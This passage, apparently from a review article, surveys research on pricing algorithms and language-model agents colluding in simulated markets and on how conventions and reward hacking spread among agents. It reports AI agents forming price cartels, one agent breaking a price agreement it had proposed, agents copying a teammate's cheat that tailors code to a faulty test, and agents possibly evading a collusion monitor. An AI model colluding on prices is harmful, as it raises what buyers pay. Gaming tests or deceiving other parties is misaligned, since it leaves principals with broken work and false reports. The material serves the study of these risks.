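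This answers the suggestion that learning about one price at a time always produces spurious collusion. It doesn't establish that the high prices of patient programs with memory reflect genuine collusion, and several critics doubt it. Abada and Lambin (2020) simulated programs that trade electricity stored in batteries, and concluded that their "seemingly collusive" decisions could come from imperfect exploration rather than great sophistication.

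Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) made a more direct attack in *Artificial Collusion*. They reduced the 2020 market to two prices, competitive and monopoly, so a strategy only has to name a price for each of four states. That leaves 256 pairs of strategies, and they could check every one. For patient programs that have nearly stopped exploring, three pairs are equilibria. In one, both sellers always charge the low price, and in another, both use the grim trigger. In the third, both follow win-stay, lose-shift, which charges the high price if the two sellers' previous prices were equal and the low price otherwise.

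Win-stay, lose-shift would pass the forced-cut test. If one seller cuts its price, the two sellers' prices differ, so both charge the low price in the next round. Their prices are then equal, and both go back up. The seller that cut gains 0.030 in the round of the cut and loses 0.115 in the next. In 1,000 simulated runs, 41% ended with both sellers using this strategy, 2.4% with both using the grim trigger, and 3.6% with permanent low prices. The remaining 53% ended in pairs of strategies that are not equilibria, so at least one seller could have earned more by switching strategy.

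Den Boer and colleagues also show that strategies which aren't collusive can produce the same fall and recovery in prices after a forced cut. A forced cut tests only one of a vast number of possible deviations, and a seller might still profit from a cleverer one. Den Boer and colleagues see no reason for alarm about Q-learning, partly because it takes so long to reach a collusive equilibrium, if it reaches one at all. But Calvano and colleagues (2023) cite work by Kevin Frick in which a different kind of learning program colludes much faster, so slowness may be a weakness of Q-learning more than a general safeguard against collusion.

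### Four tests

The dispute has produced four tests that an investigator with access to the programs could run.

| Test | If rivals' replies hold the price | If sellers are missing a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Force one seller to cut its price | Rivals cut too, and the seller ends up worse off | Rivals' replies are too weak to make the cut a loss |
| Retrain one seller against fixed rivals | It finds nothing better than the high price | It finds a way to earn more |
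| Train the programs again with more exploration | The price stays high | The price falls |
| Train the programs again without memory | The price falls to the competitive level | The price stays high |

The retraining test is the most informative because it searches over many complete pricing plans, while a forced price cut tests only one. Suppose three sellers keep their prices at 2.054 whatever the fourth does. If the fourth is retrained, it will learn to charge 1.60 and stay there, earning 0.355 every round. If thorough retraining leaves it at 2.054, the others must be reacting in a way that makes cutting its price unprofitable. When nobody can rerun the program, regret tests can check a seller's past prices for the same missed profit.

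Training without memory differs from the other tests because it produces new programs. It can show what a learning method can do without reactions, but not what the original programs were doing. Training with more exploration has the same limitation, and its results are also hard to interpret because they conflict. Adding random exploration brought the optimistic programs of Asker and colleagues closer to competition, but in the 2020 experiment the index tended to be highest where exploration was extensive and learning slow.

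In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) let programs choose among 200 prices instead of 15, with the same amount of training. Each table entry got much less experience, and the paper's price-based index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. Too little exploration can therefore keep prices high or lower them, depending on the program.

Their main contribution was applying several tests to the same programs. They trained 1,024 pairs in the 2020 market, stopped all learning, and forced one seller in each pair to cut its price for one round. The rival nearly always responded by cutting its own price, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. This part of the 2020 result holds up well.

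Then they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level instead. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival also reacted by dropping below its usual price, and both prices then recovered. Epivent and Lambin had discovered this behaviour, and Calvano and colleagues had already discussed it, pointing out that a grim trigger also punishes price rises. Calvano and colleagues still found it puzzling, because a cartel would have no obvious reason to punish a member for raising its price.

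Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offer a simpler account. Once learning stops, each combination of prices leads to only one combination in the next round. In 914 pairs of programs, all 225 combinations eventually led to the same resting point or cycle, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Even pairs with random tables returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, though more slowly. This also weakens the argument from small price cuts, because prices can pass through lower levels on their way back to the resting point without either program punishing the other.

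Finally, they computed each seller's best possible plan against its fixed rival, which is what a perfect retraining test would find. That plan raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Both sellers were already following their best plans in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

That is hard to reconcile with the 2020 experiment, in which about half the sessions ended in an equilibrium, at least in the states the programs reached, and sellers were missing only 0.2% of profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the 2020 calculation measured the gains from changing one price and then returning to the old strategy. Calvano and colleagues describe solving a system of linear equations, which fits this interpretation because finding the best plan would not normally be a linear problem. Differences in training explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. In five pairs trained until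 they met the 2020 stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan was 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, so a larger run under the original rules would be useful.

Both explanations are partly right for the 2020 programs. Rivals respond to a simple price cut in a way that makes it unprofitable, and the high prices disappear when the programs have no memory. But most sellers could have done better with a plan that took the rival's reactions into account, and they never tried one.

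A program could still learn a true punishment rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso built two such rules by hand, and both fitted in a table of the same size. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) uses a Q-learning program that learned one. After a deviation, the program charges the competitive price for a single round, and competitors earn more by going along with it than by undercutting it. A firm could also write this rule directly into its software.

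### The same bill, different remedies

At a price of 2.054, buyers lose the same amount whether the sellers have overlooked a profitable price cut or fear retaliation if they make one. But what could end the high price depends on which of these explanations is correct.

If the threat of punishment by rivals keeps the price high, no seller has a reason to cut it, and giving one seller a better program will not help buyers. A remedy has to change how the programs react to each other, for instance by stopping them from responding to a rival's last price or by making them respond more slowly. If sellers are instead overlooking a profitable price cut, the price is not an equilibrium, and the first seller to notice has good reason to cut. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, in *Collusion by mistake*, found in simulations that some more sophisticated programs exploit the seemingly collusive ones. They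 argue that better algorithms may in some situations solve the problem rather than worsen it.

But waiting for that could be expensive for buyers, because a mistake that no program tests can last as long as the programs do. Abada and Lambin suggest that a regulator could intervene while the programs are still learning. If a program can work out what other prices would have earned, its owner could also switch it to synchronous learning, but that requires reliable information about demand, which a firm may not have.

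Another option is to change which programs compete with each other. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had trained with different partners, and kept learning switched off, the index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. This suggests that the high prices depended mostly on the programs having trained together. But when Calvano and colleagues made the same swap with learning switched on, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 and then rose quickly. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the time the original pairs had taken, at an index somewhat below the old one. A regulator who changed the pairings once would probably lower prices only temporarily.

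### Programs that trade securities

The same two explanations appear in financial markets. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which a few speculators have private information about an asset's value. If they trade heavily on it, the price moves towards the true value and they reduce each other's profits, so a cartel would trade lightly. The researchers replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs, which traded more lightly and earned more than competing traders would.

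When others did little random trading and many investors ignored news, the last price was a good clue to whether somebody had traded heavily. Under these conditions, the programs traded lightly as long as prices moved moderately. After a sharp move, they all traded heavily for a time, which works as a punishment.

In noisier markets this clue was too weak, yet the programs often still traded lightly because bad luck biased their learning for longer than good luck did. If a heavy trade happens to go badly, the program lowers its table entry for heavy trades and then avoids them, so the entry stays too low. If a heavy trade happens to go well, the program repeats it, and later results correct the estimate. Dou and colleagues call the punishing pattern "artificial intelligence" and the biased one "artificial stupidity".

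Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports that profits were above the competitive level when noise was low and when it was high, but not in between. The mechanism differed between the two cases, but here too the harm was similar. The market became less liquid, meaning that others found it harder to trade without moving the price, and prices carried less information about what assets were worth.

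Goldstein considers the simulations good evidence about real markets because the programs, unlike people in a laboratory, don't know that they are in an experiment. That removes one common worry about experiments, but real trading programs may not learn in this way, and real markets may not resemble the simulated one.

In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a follow-up presented by Dou (2026), the programs can plan ahead, considering how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. The simulated market also includes investors who buy when prices rise. The programs learned to push a price up together, let these investors buy, and then sell.

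Such a scheme should be harder to sustain than a high price. Once the bubble is large, each speculator can gain by selling before the others do, and if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish whoever spoiled it. The programs overcame both problems by using price-trigger rules, without communicating. This happened when trend-following was strong, and it made price swings larger. According to Goldstein, the simpler Q-learning programs did not behave this way. In this market, more sophisticated programs left the other investors worse off, the opposite of what Lambin and colleagues hope for in product markets.

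## What language-model sellers do in shared markets

Q-learning programs need hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach high prices. Language models get there much sooner because they have already been trained on text that includes plenty about pricing and competition. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer first showed this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They had GPT-4 agents run both sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market, told them in plain English to maximise long-run profit, and ran the market for 300 rounds. The agents couldn't communicate and the instructions didn't mention coordination, yet prices rose above the competitive benchmark within a few dozen rounds. Lee notes that seemingly innocuous changes to the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose.

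Both sellers in that experiment ran the same model, whereas real competitors may buy pricing tools from different vendors. It isn't clear whether using different models would raise or lower prices. Two copies of one model may more easily settle on the same price and anticipate each other. But in a mixed market, a model that tends to set high prices could lead the others to raise theirs.

### Four vendors in one market

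Lee tested this in the four-seller market, where the competitive price is 1.331 and the monopoly price 2.054. The sellers ran the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and the Chinese company DeepSeek, with reasoning set to the lowest level each allowed. The prompt gave each agent its cost, the number of sellers and the permitted price range, 0 to 5, but not the demand formula. Every round, an agent received the last 20 rounds of prices, its own sales and profit, and two short notes it had written the round before, a plan and an insight. It then set a price and rewrote both notes.

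Four of the eleven markets had a single model, six had two sellers from each of two models, and one had all four models. Each market ran 20 times for 200 rounds. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds, and a run counts as settled if at most five of those rounds contained a price change.

| Sellers | Price | Collusion index | Consumer surplus | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
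| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.92 | 3 |
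| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 0.96 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 5 |

Some of these averages combine very different runs. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent undercuts, and the other half ended between 1.6 and 2.2. In 14 of the 20 GPT runs, the price drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, far above the monopoly price, and in two it fell below cost. These runs, rather than competition between the sellers, made the GPT index negative.

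Mixing models made no clear difference by itself. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Which models were mixed mattered more. When two Gemini sellers replaced two of the four DeepSeek sellers, the index was 0.73 instead of 0.24, and buyers were worse off by 0.29 per round. Claude and DeepSeek together scored 0.33, below the 0.52 average of the Claude-only and DeepSeek-only markets.

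Each of these comparisons is weak evidence on its own. Lee tested seven mixed markets, and none of the seven differences passes the main statistical test after correction for the number of comparisons. The low index in the market with one of each is the most convincing result, because it was almost equally low in both batches of runs.

The opening prices explain much of the pattern. Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50 in every run. Sellers then undercut one another for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing their prices. Because Gemini started highest, its markets tended to settle at the highest prices.

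The resting price is therefore partly accidental. Claude's 2.50 is exactly the midpoint of the price range in the prompt, so it may reflect that range more than the market. If it does, a different upper limit could change what buyers pay for the rest of the run. Lee used only one range, and an agent installed in a real shop would usually start from the shop's current price.

### The leader earns less

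When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. The six-cent difference shifted enough customers to DeepSeek that it captured 0.87 of the possible profit gain, while Gemini captured 0.59. Across all six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT.

Economists call this price leadership. One firm holds a high price, and the others charge slightly less and take more of the sales. The followers do better than the leader in the standard theory, and they did here too, although nobody had told the agents which one should lead.

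The two Gemini sellers still earned more by leading than they would have by imitating the followers. If their owners both switched to DeepSeek, the result would be the four-DeepSeek market, where the index is 0.24. They would no longer earn less than their rivals, but their share of the possible gain would fall by more than half. The owners therefore have good reason to let the pair keep leading, at buyers' expense.

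It is less clear why the DeepSeek sellers didn't undercut further. At these average prices, the demand formula implies that one of them could have raised its profit for a round by about 30% by cutting its price to roughly 1.50. Sellers seldom retaliated, so fear of retaliation doesn't easily explain the restraint. After round 30, a Gemini seller that a rival had just undercut lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller 18%.

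But many of those undercuts were probably tiny. About half the time, the seller was within two cents of the rival in the next round, often without having cut its own price. Unlike Calvano and colleagues, Lee didn't force any seller to make a deep price cut, so these models might still respond to one with a price war. On the evidence so far, a missed gain is the better explanation. The agents didn't know the demand formula, and the Gemini and Claude sellers had largely stopped experimenting.

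### Why two GPT sellers keep a market moving

The GPT agents planned to stay near their rivals' prices and adjust if the gap got too large. Their plans included no profit calculation. If all four sellers follow such a rule, any common price satisfies it. The market price then drifts, because a small move by one seller shifts the others and nothing brings the price back to where profit is higher.

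Two GPT sellers in a market of four are enough to keep prices from settling in most runs. They move their prices slightly towards their rivals', the other two sellers respond, and the GPT sellers adjust again. Four Gemini sellers settled in 19 of 20 runs, but two Gemini sellers with two GPT sellers settled in only one. Across all the markets, 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers settled, compared with 102 of 120 without them.

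Whether a market settled was a poor guide to how well it served anyone. The four-GPT market never settled and was the worst overall, with a total surplus of 0.55 compared with 1.35 under competition. The market with GPT and DeepSeek rarely settled, but its total surplus was 1.24 and buyers did almost as well as under competition. The market with Gemini and Claude was the only one that settled every time, and its buyers did about as well as they would under a joint monopoly.

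### Which differences break coordination

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that differences between agents break coordination. Most of its markets had two sellers, both running an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. Two patient sellers settled at a price of 1.80, which gives a collusion index of about 0.91.

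They then changed one seller at a time. When the prompt told one seller to care only about the current round's profit, the average price fell to 1.62. When one seller couldn't see its rival's past prices, it fell to 1.58. If both sellers charged the average, the indices would be about 0.49 and 0.36. Against a Q-learning program, the language model never reached a stable price in 1,000 rounds, and prices ended fairly close to the competitive 1.47. But when the second seller ran a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model, the price barely fell, to 1.78. The pair took more than twice as long to settle, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following.

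Only this last comparison resembles Lee's experiment, in which the sellers all had the same goal and information and differed only in the model they ran. The differences that lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' study were in goals, information and learning method, so the two sets of results are mostly compatible. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, also found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

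The remaining disagreement is about the number of sellers. Keppo and colleagues report prices 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and only 3% with five. But they measure every price against the two-seller benchmark of 1.47, and the competitive price falls as sellers are added. Here are the same prices against the right benchmarks, worked out from the demand formula:

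| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Price above competitive | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 0.91 |
| Three | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 1.00 |
| Four | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 0.57 |
| Five | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 0.36 |

Three sellers converged on the joint-monopoly price. With four and five sellers, coordination was weaker but remained substantial, and the five-seller figure may be too low because it uses the lowest price posted in the final round. Keppo and colleagues conclude that five sellers did not collude, on the grounds that their prices never stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. But prices can fail that test and still be well above the competitive level.

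Their check with another model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, shows why the choice between measuring price and measuring profit matters. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, well above the joint-monopoly price of 1.93, and so captured only about 0.14 of the possible gain. Making one of them short-sighted lowered the average price to 2.00. Keppo and colleagues count this as weaker collusion, but it raised the sellers' share of the possible gain to about 0.96 and also left buyers better off.

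### One seller who sets prices by hand

Some shops will keep a person in charge of prices. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies this case with a mathematical model. In the model, *N* sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to supply, the cheapest seller gets every customer, and the highest possible price is 1. The sellers' programs start in an equilibrium, which may hold the price at 1. One seller then replaces its program with a person who follows a no-regret strategy, meaning the person earns about as much over time as the best single fixed price would have earned.

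The price must drop in a large market. The sellers' profits add up to at most 1 a round, so a seller in the bottom half earns less than 2/*N*. Since the programs were in equilibrium, that seller can't gain by changing its strategy, and the person who takes over also earns less than 2/*N*. But if the other sellers often left the price high, the person could have earned more by always charging slightly less than the high price, so the price can't be high very often.

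The price can still be as high as (1 + ln *N*)/*N*, which is 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.60 with four, so a small market can be far from competitive. The result also fails if the person replaces the most profitable seller's program, or if the programs can adapt to the person, and the price can then stay close to 1 however many sellers there are. Language models may be more like the programs that adapt, because they see the recent prices every round.

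The person in this model also has to be reasonably good at finding profitable prices. The GPT sellers in Lee's markets were different from the others, but they didn't look for profitable price cuts, and the price averaged 2.06 with Gemini.

In a study of German petrol stations, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that margins in local duopolies rose after both firms adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. In laboratory experiments that Collina and colleagues cite, prices also rose as more sellers let programs set their prices.

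### Agents that can talk

The sellers described so far could communicate only through their prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When they had no channel, they used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

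Anthropic treats both results as collusion. The agreed minimum prices are good evidence of it, but the matching is weaker, because sellers who compete hard can also end up at the same price. Lee's sellers usually settled on identical prices whether the market ended near monopoly or near competition. Distinguishing collusion from competition requires the price level, which Anthropic doesn't report.

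Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model manages a vending-machine business for a year. The company instructs the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In one version, several models run machines at the same location. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel with its competitors in that version. The price of bottled water rose to $3, and the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

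Collusion hasn't steadily risen or fallen in later models from the same company. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models had. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it faced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

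Agents don't always keep these agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle (Reece, 2026). Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

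Communication therefore helps sellers find a common price, which Lee's agents had to do by trial and error, but each seller can still gain by charging a cent less. A one-cent cut to an inflated price does little for buyers.

### Forbidding collusion and punishing it

A firm or regulator could tell the agents not to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this with outside enforcement in a market where two firms choose how much to make of two products, and prices fall as output rises. Each firm can make one of the products more cheaply. The firms can collude without communicating if each makes only the product it can make more cheaply.

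The researchers scored this division of the market from 0 (no sign) to 4 (severe), relative to the competitive equilibrium. They used three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in six pairings, with 90 runs in each of three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, the prompt forbade collusion and market division. In the third, a monitoring program checked output figures for signs of division and issued a warning, then fines that rose from 35% to 100% of the round's profit, and finally a suspension.

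The reasoning behind the third condition doesn't require an agent to care about rules. Collusion stops paying when

*pS* ≥ Δπ,

where *p* is the chance that the monitor catches it, *S* is the cost of the resulting sanctions and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If colluding adds 100 and the monitor catches it half the time, the sanctions must cost at least 200.

| | No rules | Prohibition in the prompt | Enforcement |
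|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe division | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Enforcement lowered the score in all six pairings. It didn't deter the firms completely, since the monitor took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. The score is built from the same kinds of figures the monitor watches, so firms that learned to stay just under the monitor's thresholds would look less collusive. The score also measures what each firm makes, not what buyers pay. Combined profit fell by 16%, but the fines account for some of that drop.

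Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, without saying how, and the price fell from 2.31 to 1.04. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues got a very different result with the same model, where a prohibition raised the average score from 2.93 to 3.60.

The difference between the two markets probably explains this. Where each seller has one product, it can obey the prohibition by cutting its price. These sellers cut almost to cost, which left them about a tenth of the competitive profit. Where each seller has two products, it is harder to know how to obey. A competing firm would still make more of the product it makes cheaply, and a ban on dividing the market doesn't specify how much of the other product to make. Running both prohibitions in both markets would test this explanation.

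Even where a prohibition in the prompt works, a firm has little reason to write one that costs it most of its profit, and outsiders can't easily check the prompt. The monitor, by contrast, needed only output figures, market shares and prices.

### What the written reasons prove

Unlike Q-learning programs, language models write down reasons for their prices. Fish and colleagues found frequent concern about price wars in their agents' plans, and took this as a clue to why prices stayed high. The patient sellers in Keppo and colleagues' study wrote similar notes. Such notes may not explain why the models set the prices they did.

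Lee's experiment gives good reason for caution about agents' own accounts of their pricing. The DeepSeek agents described the price they settled on as tacit collusion both when it was close to the monopoly price and when it was close to the competitive price, so an investigator couldn't use that description to distinguish the two cases. Words for cooperation or coordination appeared in about half of the Gemini and Claude agents' notes and in 0.5% of the GPT agents' notes. An investigator who searched the notes for such words would have cleared the GPT sellers, even though their customers were worse off than under a joint monopoly.

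Lee treats the notes as description, not as evidence of mechanism, because other research has found that a model's stated reasoning need not match what produced its answer. But each plan goes back into the next round's prompt, so the text may influence the price even if it doesn't explain it. An investigator could test this by deleting a sentence about price wars from the plan, or adding one, and comparing the prices that follow.

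The same kind of test would help explain why agents refuse to collude. A model might turn down a cartel because it objects to price-fixing or because it expects to be caught, and it could write either reason in its notes, whatever the real one was. A simulation can vary the chance of being caught. If that risk deters the model, it should join more often when the chance is low.

Messages between agents are better evidence than private notes because rivals receive them and can change their prices in response. Sol's proposal of a $2.15 minimum was an attempt to coordinate prices, whatever Sol's reasoning was, even though Sol undercut that price as soon as the others agreed.

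## How conventions and misconduct spread among AI agents

Agents can keep following a practice simply because they see other agents following it, even if it doesn't benefit them and rivals wouldn't punish them for stopping. Language models are prone to this because they readily continue patterns in the text they are given, and in a group much of that text records what other agents did.

### Agreeing on a letter

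Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied a mild case, in which a group has to settle on a name. They ran 24 copies of one model and repeatedly paired two at random. Each agent picked a name from a list of ten letters without seeing its partner's choice. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50.

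The prompt listed the agent's last five encounters and described a two-player game. It didn't mention a wider group, so no agent knew which letter was popular overall. Agents also earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

Most early encounters failed, but agents that had matched a partner tended to use the same letter again, and agents that had failed tended to switch to their partner's letter. A letter that a few agents happened to share produced more matches and gained more users, until it was the only one left. With three of the four models, this took about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

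### A preference that no agent started with

All the letters paid the same, so each should have been equally likely to win. In practice, groups had favourites. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups chose M in 26 of 40 runs, which could be chance.)

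To trace how the Llama preference arose, the researchers recorded what an agent chose after each possible history. In the second encounter, agents repeated a successful letter 99.4% of the time and dropped an unsuccessful one 97.3% of the time. They treated both letters alike, and M's overall share was still close to half.

The difference appeared in the third encounter, most clearly among agents that had failed twice. An agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while an agent that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, M's share rose to 56%. Each match on M made agents more likely to choose M again, so this small lead grew until the whole group used M.

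A test of one agent with an empty memory would miss this preference, because the preference depends on the agent's past interactions with other agents.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had AI agents try to agree on one of two socially loaded words. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Given "her" and "his", groups settled on "her" with two of the four models and on "his" with the other two, although single agents hardly differed. Larger groups were more predictable, and above a certain size, groups that agreed at all always agreed on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, so a trial with a small group can fail to predict how a large one will behave.

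### How many agents it takes to change the letter

Once a group had settled on Q or M, Flint Ashery and colleagues introduced committed agents that always used the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents were needed to convert the rest of the group.

| Model | Group size | To replace M | To replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
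| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 | 11 |

The figure is zero for Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q because they moved to M without any committed agents. The other figures range from 2% to 67% of the group, compared with about 25% in similar experiments with people. Most include only conversions within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might also succeed given more time.

Payoffs can't explain this range. Both letters had the same payoff, so an agent that wanted to match as many partners as possible would switch once more than half of them used the new letter. The one-third threshold in the earlier A/B game also came from payoffs. Finding the threshold for language models requires measuring how the agents respond to what they have seen.

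*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) explains such changes by precedent. A single dissenter adds one weak precedent to many old ones, but many dissenters acting together quickly change what everyone remembers. This fits the Claude groups, where five committed agents out of 24 would account for about one of every other agent's last five encounters.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may only be reproducing material about such games from their training data. They described the game to 14 models, and most correctly identified it as a coordination game in which repeating a successful choice is a good strategy.

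Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that all the models they asked assumed the game had only one partner. An agent that followed the best advice for a game with one partner would stay with its first successful letter, which would stop a large group from agreeing. Recognising the game also doesn't explain why a minority can overturn a letter the group has settled on. The reply is convincing on these points, though it doesn't show that the agents organise themselves as people do. In any case, a convention can be just as hard to change if the agents learned their habits from papers about coordination.

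### Copying a teammate's cheat

Misconduct can spread in much the same way. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could check its code against some tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and required the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

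Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Copying may not explain all of that difference. In a live team, a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will probably tempt its teammates too. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. But copying still had a large effect. When Vaid planted the records and varied only the number of accepted cheats, cheating rose from 44% with none to 96% with one.

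Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater.

Vaid offers two explanations, and both seem partly right. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why changing the label changes how many of them copy the cheat. The cheat also shows agents how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass, which would explain why they copy even rejected cheats. Because rejected cheats remain visible in the record, Vaid suggests testing whether removing them would stop the spread.

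Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early enough. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the record marked as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, but when they posted warnings, it reached 12%.

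Models differ greatly in how readily they copy cheating, and one company's models are not reliably safer than another's. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied one type of cheat in up to 85% of its submissions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 hardly copied at all.

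### Alike without copying

Agents can behave alike without influencing one another. In its August 2026 study, Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game together and started them at the same time. Eighteen of them created branches (separate lines of work on the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. Anthropic classifies these cases as conformity, but the agents ran the same model in nearly the same situation and would probably have made the same choices alone.

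Agents that behave alike can do harm even without copying one another. When Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Another of Anthropic's experiments comes closer to group pressure. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, and the better one came out ahead only if the group also considered facts known only to individual agents. Groups chose correctly in 17% to 36% of cases with most models and in about 85% with Claude Mythos 5. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. These figures don't distinguish between agents ignoring a fact another agent shared and agents never mentioning their own.

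### Similar spread, different harm

The letter M and the cheat both spread because agents saw others use them, and in both cases a group did something its members rarely or never favoured alone. But saying M instead of Q harms nobody, while the cheat leaves the principal with code that gives a wrong answer and no warning that one of the tests is faulty.

The harmless pattern is also harder for a single agent to leave. An agent that goes back to Q in a group of M-players loses 50 points in every encounter. An agent that stops cheating loses its pass on the faulty test, but it loses no more or less whatever its teammates do, and its principal is better off. So an observer can't tell whether a practice is harmful by looking at how it spreads or, as in the A/B game, at how firmly it holds.

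### Tests for copying

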